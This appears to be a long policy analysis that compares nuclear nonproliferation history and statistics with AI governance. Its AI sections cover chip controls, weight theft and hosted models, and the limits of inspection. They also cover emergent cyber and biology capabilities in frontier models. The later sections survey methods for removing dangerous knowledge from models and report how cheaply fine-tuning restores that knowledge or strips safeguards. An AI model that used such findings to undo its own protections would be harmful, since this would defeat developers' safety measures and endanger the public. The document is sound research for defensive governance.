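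### Other leaks, and aid that led to no weapon

France's help to Israel was much more direct. In 1958 Israel had an atomic energy commission and a small research reactor. By 1965, according to *Importing the Bomb* (Kroenig, 2009), France had built it a large plutonium-producing reactor and a reprocessing plant at Dimona, supplied a weapon design, trained Israeli scientists and let Israeli observers attend French nuclear tests. Israel assembled its first weapon by 1967. France deliberately helped with the dangerous steps, so Dimona is poor evidence about the risk of sharing everything else. It does suggest how much time help with those steps can save. Israel went from a small research programme to a weapon in nine years, while India took fourteen years from the start-up of CIRUS to its test. Indian politics accounts for some of the difference.

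Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, examined the IAEA's technical cooperation programme, which provides training, equipment and expert advice. A former IAEA inspector told them that all the uranium in Pakistan's weapons programme came from sources developed with this help and passed through a processing plant that the IAEA programme had also supported. Inspectors checked the uranium in Pakistan's declared power programme but could not check the uranium for its weapons. If this one unnamed official's account is right, the agency fed a weapons programme by helping a country find and process its own ore, without helping it with enrichment or reprocessing.

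Brown and Kaplow also report a former inspector's account of a uranium project in Syria. The IAEA approved the project on a smaller scale than Syria had wanted, but Syria still gained contacts among private suppliers who could have supported a larger one. Scientific visits can have similar effects. In 1968 and 1969 P. K. Iyengar, later Ramanna's deputy on the Indian bomb, led a team around the Soviet nuclear laboratories at Dubna, and on returning he began developing a plutonium-fuelled reactor. The IAEA alone provided more than 12,570 person-years of training between 1958 and 2006. Nearly all of this training was presumably harmless, but the knowledge it gave people cannot be taken back.

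Iraq acquired much of its equipment without any aid programme. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) recounts that after Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to enrichment and obtained the technology largely unnoticed. In 1983 the CIA found no identifiable weapons programme in Iraq and judged that a bomb by the 1990s would depend critically on a foreign reactor, although Iraq was pursuing enrichment instead. By the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was probably only a few years from a crude weapon. Strict terms on reactors and training would not have caught this, since Iraq was buying what it needed elsewhere.

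Many countries received substantial help and built no weapon. Japan had French assistance with reprocessing, one of the most sensitive kinds of civil help, from 1971 and never pursued a bomb. Taiwan and Brazil did pursue one, and both had help with the dangerous steps, Taiwan from France and Brazil from Germany. In the 1970s the United States tried to block or restrict exports of enrichment and reprocessing technology to Taiwan, Brazil, Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. Miller judges that it succeeded at least partly in all five cases, although Pakistan still got the bomb with Chinese help.

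Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing from the history of Yugoslavia that civil cooperation may often hamper a developing country's capacity to build weapons. Yugoslavia considered a bomb and later began building a power reactor, but it never took serious steps towards a weapon. A single case can show that aid need not speed up a weapons programme, but not how often aid slows one down.

### Counting the cases

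Examples supported both sides, so researchers turned to statistics. They usually compare country-years (one country observed for one year) to test whether weapons programmes or weapons appear more often in countries that have received assistance. Fuhrmann (2009) used the broadest definition of assistance in *Spreading Temptation*, and Kroenig used one of the narrowest.

| Study | Assistance counted | Period | Main result |
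|---|---|---|---|
| Fuhrmann | More than 2,000 civil cooperation agreements between pairs of governments | 1950–2000 | Recipients were more likely to start a weapons programme and to get the bomb, especially if they faced security threats |
| Kroenig | Weapon designs, weapons-grade material, or help building enrichment or reprocessing plants | 1945–2000 | Recipients' risk of getting the bomb was about eight times as high |
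| Brown and Kaplow | IAEA projects on reactors and on finding and preparing their fuel | 1972–2000 | With many such projects, the chance of having a weapons programme in a given year rose from 0.14 to 0.75 percent |
| Miller | Power reactors, operating or under construction | 1954–2000 | Countries with reactors had 1.4 times the odds of starting a weapons programme, a difference that chance could explain |

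Kroenig's result offers the best support for withholding the two dangerous steps. The data cover 156 countries and 5,901 country-years, and the 711 percent increase in risk holds after controlling for wealth, industry, rivalries, alliances and type of government. But only nine countries acquired weapons in the period, and only three of those (China, Israel and Pakistan) had received this kind of help. With so few cases, the standard error implies a 95 percent range from a little over twice the risk to 28 times. Removing any one of the three countries did not change the finding, so the link is probably real, but the 711 percent figure is too imprecise to plan around. Industrial capacity had a much larger estimated effect, multiplying the risk by about thirty.

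Kroenig's twelve recipients do not include India. His definition of sensitive assistance excludes supplying reactors and training, and he evidently did not count the American design for the Trombay reprocessing plant either. A donor therefore cannot use the study to judge whether a reactor like CIRUS is safe to give.

Fuhrmann does count reactors and training, and concludes that even this apparently innocuous help makes weapons more likely, so no civil nuclear assistance is free of proliferation risk. The weakness is that the data count agreements, which don't always lead to deliveries. Miller points out that more than twenty countries in the data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a power reactor. If agreements alone are correlated with weapons programmes, the cause could be the training and research that came with them, or governments excited by nuclear technology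 may both sign more agreements and think more about bombs.

Four critics, including Kroenig, replied to the claim. The same journal published their reply with Fuhrmann's response as *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). Kroenig's study had treated reactors and scientific exchanges as less relevant to building weapons, so the two data sets were bound to lead to different advice about them.

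Brown and Kaplow separate IAEA projects by type. Countries with weapons programmes took part in many more reactor and fuel projects than countries without them, but in slightly fewer medical and industrial projects. Reactor and fuel projects accounted for less than 6 percent of project spending in 2010, compared with about 18 percent for health and 14 percent for farming. The agency could therefore have dropped its riskiest category and kept nearly all of its project budget for the rest, though countries hoping for nuclear power would have objected.

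The estimated effect is large in relative terms but small in absolute terms. The average country had 0.7 of these projects at a time. Raising that to 4.1, two standard deviations above the average, multiplied the predicted chance of a weapons programme by five, but the chance stayed below 1 percent. The effect was larger for a country already under suspicion. With the other variables set to match Iran in 2000, the same increase in projects raised the predicted chance by 12 percentage points.

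Miller's evidence suggests the opposite. Between 1945 and 2009, 28 countries built or inherited power reactors, finished or not, without pursuing a weapon. Only five countries that did pursue one had started a power programme first, and only one of them, Argentina, had a reactor running when its weapons programme began. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina wanted a bomb.

The yearly rates don't clearly support either side. Countries with a power reactor operating or under construction started weapons programmes in 0.51 percent of country-years, and other countries in 0.20 percent. Multiplying these rates by the country-years behind them gives only four starts in the first group and eleven in the second, so the difference rests on few cases. Counting only reactors in operation reverses the comparison, with one start in 592 country-years against fourteen in 5,606. Miller then ran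 nine models with different measures and controls. The estimated effect of a power programme was negative in seven and statistically distinguishable from zero in none. As Miller concedes, events this rare make any real effect hard to detect, so the result is stronger evidence against a very strong link than against a modest one.

Miller gives two reasons why a nuclear power programme might restrain a government from seeking weapons, even though it adds to the country's skills. The programme attracts attention, because foreign companies work on the site, intelligence agencies know where to look and the reactor is usually subject to inspection. It also exposes the country to sanctions that could cut off its fuel supply. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had operating nuclear power programmes, but only twelve made fuel rods for light water reactors, the most common type.

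Neither reason applied to CIRUS, which had Indian fuel and no inspectors. Miller also leaves research reactors out of the analysis, so the reassuring result covers the power stations that most countries want, but not reactors like CIRUS, which supplied material for India's bomb. For a donor, a large power station with imported fuel and inspections may well be safer to supply than a much smaller research reactor without them.

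### Which came first, the aid or the ambition

If every country that received a certain kind of nuclear assistance later built a bomb, the assistance might have made the bomb possible, or governments that had already decided to build one might have sought the assistance. Researchers call the second possibility reverse causation, and it does happen. France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after starting weapons programmes. A study that only checked which countries had both power reactors and weapons programmes would wrongly count these as cases of nuclear power leading to weapons.

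Selection is a related difficulty, because suppliers' reasons for helping a country can also be reasons for that country to want a bomb. Kroenig found in separate work that governments tend to give sensitive assistance to countries that share an enemy with them. A country with a dangerous enemy may want nuclear weapons whether or not anyone helps it. In Kroenig's data, 76 percent of the country-years with sensitive assistance belonged to countries with a long-running rivalry, compared with 27 percent of those without it.

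To deal with this, Kroenig matched each country-year of assistance with the most similar one without it, comparing wealth, industry, rivalries and other traits. After matching, the two groups looked much alike, with rivalries in 77 and 74 percent of country-years. The estimated effect of assistance grew to an increase of more than 1,200 percent. But matching can balance only measured traits, and no data set records secret decisions to build a bomb. France and Israel, for example, had surely discussed the purpose of Dimona before construction began.

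In a separate test, Kroenig looked only at the 18 countries that already had weapons programmes, and so wanted a bomb to some degree. Sensitive help still made success about four times as likely in any given year, although the 95 percent range runs from barely above no effect to 17 times as likely. This is reasonable evidence that withholding the dangerous steps slows down a country that has decided to build a bomb, which is the policy's main purpose.

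Brown and Kaplow used timing instead, since aid that tempts countries into weapons programmes should come before those programmes. They found that reactor and fuel projects still predicted the start of a weapons programme three years later, though only at a weak level of significance. Three years is also a short time in nuclear planning, and a government could have made its decision well before it told anyone. Projects did not predict whether a country would continue an existing programme three years later. Brown and Kaplow suspect that the help tempts some governments and that others seek it out.

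The two explanations call for different responses. If help tempts governments to seek bombs, donors should give less of it. If governments that already want bombs request particular kinds of help, those requests can help donors identify them, and a donor who refuses every request loses that chance. Brown and Kaplow suggest using requests this way. By their own figures, though, more than 99 percent of otherwise average countries with many reactor and fuel projects had no weapons programme in a given year. A donor should therefore look more closely at a heavy user of such projects, but accusing it of having a weapons programme would nearly always be a mistake.

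### Warning signs for a programme officer

The officer handling a request rarely knows what a government has secretly decided. But some of the signs that revealed India's programme were visible in contracts, reactor designs and construction sites.

A missing inspection clause is the easiest sign to spot. A government that refuses inspectors is asking the donor to rely on its own definition of "peaceful". The officer should check who may visit, what they may measure and how long the right lasts. The clause should cover both the donated equipment and any material the recipient makes with it, because India's plutonium came from Indian fuel. Since 1978 the United States has required recipients of its nuclear exports to accept safeguards at all their nuclear facilities, including those that other countries supplied.

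The design may also suit plutonium production better than the declared purpose. Natural uranium with heavy water or graphite is the classic combination for making plutonium, and the officer can repeat the CIRUS calculation in a minute for any proposed reactor of that kind. If a hospital needs isotopes, the officer can ask why a much smaller reactor would not do. If the purpose is electricity, the reactor should be connected to the grid. In the early 2000s, satellite pictures of North Korea's supposed power reactors showed no power lines.

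The most serious sign is a recipient building the enrichment or reprocessing plant that suppliers have withheld. Nehru approved India's reprocessing plant while the CIRUS reactor was still under construction, when Canada and the United States had the most leverage. Such plants rarely make economic sense for a country with only a few reactors, so the officer should ask how much fuel the plant would handle, for which reactors, and what it would cost to buy the service abroad. Japan shows that a country can have such a plant without any interest in weapons, but the plant still changes what the rest of the aid could be used for, so the donor should reconsider the whole package once construction starts.

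Staff moving to military work is harder to see. India's device needed about 75 scientists, few enough to leave a large civil programme without anyone outside noticing. A donor can keep in touch with the people it trained, ask where they now work, and notice when a country that used to request courses on isotopes starts asking about handling plutonium. None of the four statistical studies tracked where trainees went, so the evidence for treating such moves as a warning sign comes from individual histories.

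Spotting a warning sign is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on it. Former officials told Brown and Kaplow that before 2005 the IAEA's safeguards department saw technical cooperation projects only after they were approved. One recalled marking several projects as risky when the department was finally able to review a set before approval. Nobody had flagged a project before, and the people running the review had no procedure for what to do next.

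## Looking for an equivalent step in AI development

Nuclear suppliers could keep enrichment and reprocessing plants at home and still let other countries have power stations. Asking the same three questions about each stage of making and using a model helps show whether AI offers anything similar. The questions cover benefit, policing and the cost of managing alone.

### From chips to answers

The most tangible stage of AI development is making the chips. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares chips to uranium because both are scarce inputs that regulators could track. Centrifuges are a closer match, because a training run does not use up the chips and their owner can reuse them for other work. Few companies make the chips. Belfield counts between 6 and 59 manufacturers for each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls,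 while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The most advanced AI chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips, so a government could control them without restricting ordinary computing. Finding them after they have been sold is harder. Chips give off no radiation, and AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) cites reports of large-scale smuggling into China.

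Data and training methods are much harder for a supplier to control. Much of the text that developers train on is public, and methods spread through published papers and staff who change employers. In a study of Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, Toby Ord expected the key ideas of a secret AI project to leak at a similar rate, even with security as tight as at Los Alamos (reviewed in Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

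A large training run is the stage most like enrichment, since it needs a great many specialised machines and most users don't need to do their own. It is also far more conspicuous than enrichment because it uses much more power. Belfield expected the largest run possible by 2030 to need a data centre drawing 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people, whereas a centrifuge plant that fuels a large reactor draws about 2 megawatts. An outside observer could easily find such a data centre, but could not tell whether its chips were training a new model or answering customers' questions.

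After that, the work takes far fewer resources. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model to remove the developer's protections easily and cheaply (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). Running a model also takes much less compute than training it (Sastry et al., 2024, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*). A country that diverts ordinary reactor fuel still needs centrifuges to do about a quarter of the enrichment work, whereas someone who obtains a model's weights has very little left to do and can do it on rented computers.

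| Stage in AI | Nearest nuclear equivalent | Can a user benefit without having it? | Can outsiders recognise and police it? | What would a recipient need to supply it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Centrifuges | Yes, through a hosted model | Partly: few companies make them, but buyers can hide them | Many years to build an industry; less time to smuggle |
| Data | Uranium ore | Yes | Hardly | Little for public text, more for laboratory records |
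| Training methods | Knowledge of how to enrich or reprocess | Yes | Hardly | Published research and a few experienced people |
| Large training run | Enrichment | Yes | They can find the site, but need access to learn its purpose | Hundreds of millions of dollars, and the chips |
| Later training | Enriching reactor fuel further | Yes, if the provider adapts the model | Hardly, once the recipient has the weights | A small fraction of the original cost |
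| Weights | A stock of enriched uranium | Yes, through a hosted model | Only while the developer keeps the file secure | A download if a good enough model is public; otherwise a theft or a new training run |
| Running the model | Running a reactor | No | The provider can, if it hosts the model | Rented computers, once the recipient has the weights |

Most of the table looks encouraging. A clinic can use a hosted model without owning chips or training anything, much as a power company can buy fuel without owning a centrifuge. The last row is the problem, because a model has to be run to benefit anyone, and running it can also do harm. Ordinary reactor fuel can't be used in a bomb until another plant has processed it, but a hosted model can produce either a repaired program or a working attack on one, and the customer can use either immediately. Keeping the training run at home therefore limits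 who can build a model, but not what customers can do with it.

### Counting uranium and copying weights

Uranium removed from an enrichment plant leaves a shortfall in the plant's accounts, so IAEA inspectors know to look for it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original files in place, so the developer can't detect the copying by checking for missing files, however often it checks.

Stealing highly enriched uranium that contains 25 kg of uranium-235 gives a thief enough for roughly one bomb, whereas someone who steals a model's weights can run as many copies as the available computers allow and can give the file to others without losing it. Developers who publish weights allow this copying on purpose. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues see no direct nuclear parallel to the risk from releasing weights. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) quotes two other experts who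 say much the same about releasing powerful models to the public.

Reactors also use up their fuel, so the operator needs more every few years, and the supplier can refuse to sell it. Chips give suppliers some similar leverage because, as Belfield points out, each generation falls behind within years or even months, and a country that cannot buy the next one struggles to keep up with the leading developers. Withholding new chips can therefore slow down a competitor, but a model the recipient already has will keep working just as well because its weights do not wear out.

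### Useful and dangerous skills from the same training run

A power reactor makes electricity and plutonium together, which economists call joint production, but a customer who wants only the electricity doesn't need the plant that extracts the plutonium. Training a general-purpose model can also produce useful and dangerous skills together, but users need no equivalent extra step to get at the dangerous ones. The only barriers are the model's training to refuse and any checks the provider adds.

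The clearest evidence comes from computer security. In April 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected organisations, largely because it was so good at attacking software. Anthropic explained where that ability came from in a technical post of 7 April, *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*. Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that the company had not explicitly trained the model to attack software, and that the ability followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Rathod (2026), in a commentary on the post, adds that the same improvements made the model better at patching vulnerabilities.

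These were large gains. On CyberGym, which tests whether AI agents can exploit vulnerabilities in real software, the model scored 83.1 percent, compared with 66.6 percent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.6, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. In tests by the British government's AI Security Institute, the model carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when it was told to attack and given network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely manage beginner-level tasks.

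The two skills unsurprisingly grew together, since programmers fixing a flaw and attackers exploiting it both have to find it and understand how the program fails. But the overlap is incomplete. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that what worried Anthropic most was the model's ability to go further, turning flaws into building blocks and combining those into a complete attack. A bank's security team can often fix a flaw without seeing a finished attack, so some of the dangerous skill might be separable in principle. But Anthropic never trained the model on that skill separately, so it could not have kept the skill out just by omitting one part of the training.

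Biology provides a second case. Gene therapists use small viruses called adeno-associated viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it described a test in which models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of such a virus's outer shell. Anthropic had not explicitly trained its Mythos-class models, its most capable, for this task, but they did better than specialised protein models. The test drew on unpublished work by the company Dyno Therapeutics, so the models are unlikely to have remembered the answers.

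Anthropic thinks the same ability could help people design dangerous viruses. The test does not establish this, because shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting and a gene-therapy virus is not a weapon. It does show that a general model can acquire a specialised and sensitive skill that its developer did not aim for. Anthropic evidently took the risk seriously, since it sends most biology and chemistry requests from Fable's ordinary users to a weaker model.

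A model that was not explicitly trained for a task may still have been trained on a great deal of text about it, since text collected from the internet includes molecular biology papers and accounts of old software flaws. Developers might therefore weaken a dangerous skill by filtering out such text before training, or by making the finished model unlearn it, provided the useful skill survives. Joint production of useful and dangerous skills is also mainly a problem of the most capable general models. A small model that only identifies crop diseases from photographs is unlikely to learn how to hack into a bank, so a country that needs only such a model can have it with little risk.

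### Why governments accept nuclear inspectors

Even when a dangerous activity is physical, the people responsible for it may refuse inspection. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines 24 technologies with which countries have armed themselves, and how each one's civilian uses affected attempts to limit it. It rates the technologies on two scales. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use, judging by the technology's appearance, how people develop and deploy it, and how fast they could convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the economy use the technology.

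Inspectors need to see more when military and civilian uses look alike. If the technology is also widely used, any inspection could expose secrets unrelated to the agreement. Governments then cannot verify the agreement without inspections more intrusive than they will accept.

Nuclear technology does badly on the first scale because the same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material. It does well on the second because it has few uses and its facilities tend to be separate from the rest of the military and the economy. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use IAEA inspectors for industrial espionage on nuclear technology, but they did not expect the inspectors to learn anything important about the rest of the armed forces or the economy. Vaynman and Volpe think this is a large part of why countries accepted such intrusive inspection.

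They expect AI to do badly on both scales, which puts it in what they call the dead zone. They also place drones, cyber weapons, biotechnology since the 1950s, motor vehicles, and satellites since about 1970 there. Governments have reached almost no arms control agreements on any of these. The exception is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems.

This seems right for AI as a whole, but "AI" covers stages that would score differently. The study left out components and means of production, so it never rated chips or data centres. Advanced chip factories are very few and easy to recognise. A large data centre is easy to find but sits nearer the dead zone, because it may serve banks and hospitals as well as train models. Sastry and colleagues warn that inspectors who came only to count chips might learn other sensitive information, and that current methods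 of monitoring how the chips are used are probably too intrusive for countries to accept. Running a model on one's own computers belongs well inside the dead zone.

A technology's position on these scales can also change. The United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze in 1964, when military rockets and space launchers looked much alike. By the early 1970s, military rockets stood in hardened silos, and the two countries could agree on limits. Satellites moved in the opposite direction on these scales, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Developers could make AI easier to inspect by training their largest models in buildings used for nothing else, though they would lose some flexibility and probably some money.

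The scales measure how hard it is to check someone who has the technology, which is not a direct measure of separability. For example, an enrichment plant is hard to tell from a weapons plant, but a fuel customer doesn't have an enrichment plant, so there is much less to check. A country that receives a model's weights does have the dual-use part, and inspectors could find out how people were using it only if the government let them into ordinary offices and laboratories.

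### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Afina and Lewis (2023), in *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI*, reject the comparison mainly on physical grounds. Nuclear weapons require special materials, which inspectors can detect even in tiny traces, whereas AI is software with uses throughout society. This argument is strong for model weights but weaker for training, which they accept can need heavy investment and supercomputers. They also wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI. Tests of Mythos Preview have since made the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks, at least, much less hypothetical.

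The policy researcher Miles Brundage is more favourable to the analogy. In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* (2025), he argues that inspectors could monitor the supply of computing hardware far more easily than the supply of nuclear technology. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates production of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. By contrast, nine countries have nuclear weapons. Comparing companies with countries is a little odd, and Belfield makes the point better by counting manufacturers on both sides. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also finds parallels between chips and nuclear material, since both are expensive, can be counted, and come from a concentrated supply chain.

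Brundage makes the stronger argument about who can train a leading model, but that argument shows less about whether the benefits can be separated from the dangerous capability. If a supplier refuses to sell centrifuges, an honest customer loses very little because it can buy fuel instead. But a customer who is refused chips loses everything it would have done with them, from translation to drug design. The supplier can offer a hosted model instead, but that model again combines the useful and dangerous skills.

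The AI Frontiers article gives three reasons for rejecting the analogy. The first is that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology. Of the three, this is the strongest reason to doubt that AI's benefits can be shared without the dangerous capability, because a supplier cannot list the harmless uses and build a product that does only those.

The second is that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. That is broadly true, but by stressing scarce raw materials, the article makes nuclear technology sound easier to control than it was. Suppliers tried to withhold enrichment and reprocessing plants, but India and Iran built their own.

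The third reason is that even an old, crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. AI therefore has no obvious equivalent of the significant quantity, which makes it hard to say where controls should begin. This partly helps designers of a sharing programme, because a model some way behind the best may do most of what a recipient wants. But the article also raises the possibility that such models will be good enough for criminals and for core military tasks, which would make sharing them risky too.

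The sources agree more that controls can delay competitors. AI Frontiers accepts that export controls can give a country time before its competitors catch up, and Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may affect when others get a capability more than whether they do. The length of the delay depends partly on whether progress keeps requiring bigger training runs. Belfield assumes it will, but concedes that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

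Brundage is also cautious about how much warning inspectors could give. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran aimed to keep the country about a year from a bomb, to give other governments time to respond. In AI, some important changes might take hours or seconds, and a company could switch off a safety feature without anyone outside noticing. Brundage thinks an agency could keep track of the ten largest data centres, but would find the top hundred much harder and the top thousand harder still. An agency that wants a year's warning would have to watch for new chip factories and very large training sites, because few other preparations would take a recipient that long.

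## Testing whether dangerous knowledge can be removed from a model

Training a general-purpose model tends to produce useful and dangerous skills together. If a developer could remove the dangerous ones, a supplier could share the weights with much less risk. The Acheson-Lilienthal committee had hoped to make reactor fuel safer to share in a similar way, by denaturing it. Researchers have tested removal mostly on biology. They can remove a model's knowledge of a narrow subject with little harm to its other skills, but anyone who has the weights can usually restore it easily.

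### Three methods of removal

Data filtering keeps dangerous texts out of training. The developer chooses a subject to remove, uses a program to score every document in the training collection, discards those that score too high, and trains a new model from scratch on the rest. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) reduced the compute this takes by first searching each document for a list of suspicious terms. They kept documents with fewer than two of the terms and flagged the others. In one version of the filter, a small language model then checked some of the flagged documents. In a stricter version, the researchers discarded everything flagged. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the compute used for training.

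Unlearning starts from a finished model. The developer collects some texts on the unwanted subject and others on subjects the model should keep, then fine-tunes the model to turn its internal activity to noise when it reads the unwanted texts and leave that activity unchanged when it reads the others. This is much cheaper than training a new model, but the knowledge often remains in the model.

A newer method lets the model read the dangerous texts but confines what it learns from them to a part of the network that the developer can delete. *Gradient Routing* (2024), by Alex Cloud and colleagues, introduced the approach. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking, which reserves a small part of every layer for the unwanted subject. It treats texts differently according to their labels:

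1. When the model trains on a text labelled as unwanted, the whole network helps to predict the next word, but only the reserved part changes as a result.
2. When it trains on a text labelled as safe, the reserved part is off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
3. Texts without a clear label change the whole network in the usual way.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

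The method works well despite labelling mistakes, because once the reserved part specialises in a subject, unlabelled texts on that subject mostly change the same part. Shilov and colleagues tested this by training a small model on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. The training data included 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens (words or pieces of words). The part of the network that remained after deletion had learned only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens.

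Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, gave one model four deletable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run produces 16 versions of the model, whereas data filtering would need 16 runs. A provider could offer the virology module to a vetted laboratory and withhold it from everyone else.

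### Effects on dangerous and ordinary skills

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. Their stricter filter removed 8 to 9 percent of the documents. They then tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for random guessing, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never saw the choices side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filtered models showed no clear loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

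Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed texts about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data. Accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, a drop that removed a third of the model's margin over random guessing. Scores on ordinary subjects did not drop significantly. When the filter included the scoring program that had best sorted the researchers' artificial sample documents, the resulting model scored slightly higher on harmful knowledge than an unfiltered one. A filter's accuracy on sample documents is therefore weak evidence of how well it will reduce harmful knowledge in the finished model.

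Developers can also filter out individual words and phrases instead of whole documents. Rathi and Radford (2026) tested this in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an ordinary model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. When they removed whole documents instead, the model did as well as an ordinary one trained with about one-thirtieth of the compute. The finer filter slightly reduced the model's knowledge of biology but had no noticeable effect on more distant subjects.

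Deleting modules worked about as well as data filtering in Roland and colleagues' model of 800 million weights, with almost no loss on general text. When the researchers labelled only half the training data, however, the model without its modules still predicted the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model does 60 percent of the way through training. Data filtering removed less, leaving a model that matched an ordinary one 85 percent of the way through, because the unlabelled texts on those subjects stayed in the training data.

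### How much retraining restores the knowledge

A recipient who holds the weights can fine-tune the model on the missing subject, and unlearning resists this least. Shilov and colleagues removed biology from models trained on Wikipedia, then retrained them until they predicted biology articles as well as an ordinary model. The unlearned model took 50 steps, or rounds of adjustments to the weights. The model with its reserved part deleted took 350, as did the model trained with the stricter of two data filters.

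Some protections added after training fail even when nobody is trying to remove them. O'Brien and colleagues tested circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects, and found that it quickly lost its effect when they fine-tuned the model on harmless text unrelated to biology. A health ministry that adapted such a model to a local language might therefore restore the dangerous knowledge by accident. The filtered models did not have this problem.

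The table includes an experiment on protein models from *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026).

| Experiment | Model size (weights) | Material removed or confined | Effect on ordinary skills | Result of retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | 8–9% of documents, chosen by biological terms | No clear loss | Much of the effect lasted through 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens |
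| Chen and colleagues | "Medium" | Texts on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | No significant loss | Not tested |
| Rathi and Radford | Up to 1.8 billion | Medical words and phrases | Slight loss in biology | Recovery took 13 times as many tokens as after unlearning |
| Shilov and colleagues | 254 million | Biology articles, 3.7% of the text | Like losing about 5% of training compute | Recovery took 350 steps, against 50 after unlearning |
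| Roland and colleagues | 800 million | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | Almost none | Resisted about 0.5 million tokens as well as data filtering did |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Up to 3 billion | All viral proteins and their close relatives | Almost none | Full recovery for less than 80 dollars |

The size of data filtering's advantage over unlearning depends on what is filtered out. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, recovering the removed knowledge took thirteen times as many tokens after filtering individual words and phrases as after unlearning, but only one and a half times as many after filtering whole documents.

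Maiwald and colleagues calculate that ten thousand steps of retraining would cost less than 100 dollars. The 305 million tokens used in this retraining are less than 0.1 percent of the number O'Brien and colleagues used to train the model originally.

Suitable text may be harder to get than compute. O'Brien and colleagues note that the WMDP tests and their accompanying texts cost more than $200,000 to make. They think collecting good material on a truly dangerous subject could take tens of thousands of dollars and expert help, which would hinder an amateur far more than a government.

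### Biology models trained without viruses

Some biology models learn from protein or gene sequences instead of ordinary language. Developers usually publish the models' weights, and data filtering has been the main protection. The training data for Evo 2, a genome model, left out viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms.

Maiwald and colleagues, several of them from the AI Security Institute, trained protein models of five sizes. They trained two versions of each, one on data that included viral proteins and one on data with those proteins filtered out. In one test, the models predicted how mutations change a protein. Between the smallest and the largest size, the unfiltered models' correlation with laboratory measurements on viral proteins rose by 0.196, while the filtered models' correlation rose by only 0.071. On non-viral proteins, the two versions improved almost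 equally. Most of the filter's effect on viral proteins came from retroviruses, and in some other virus families it made almost no difference.

Fine-tuning then restored nearly all of the lost performance. The recovery that used the most compute, in the model with 3 billion weights, needed 12 to 20 hours of work from a single high-end AI chip. By a common rule of thumb (six operations per weight for each token), that is less than half a percent of the compute used to train the model. The compute needed rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle in much larger models. But the sequences needed for fine-tuning are mostly public, so collecting them would not add the burden that O'Brien and colleagues expect for dangerous texts.

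Evo 2 was no more resistant to retraining. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports that after less than an hour of retraining on one chip, the model predicted viral sequences about as well as the harmless ones it had originally trained on. Its predictions also improved for a species that the researchers had left out of the retraining. There was no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison, so these results do not show how much of the lost ability came back.

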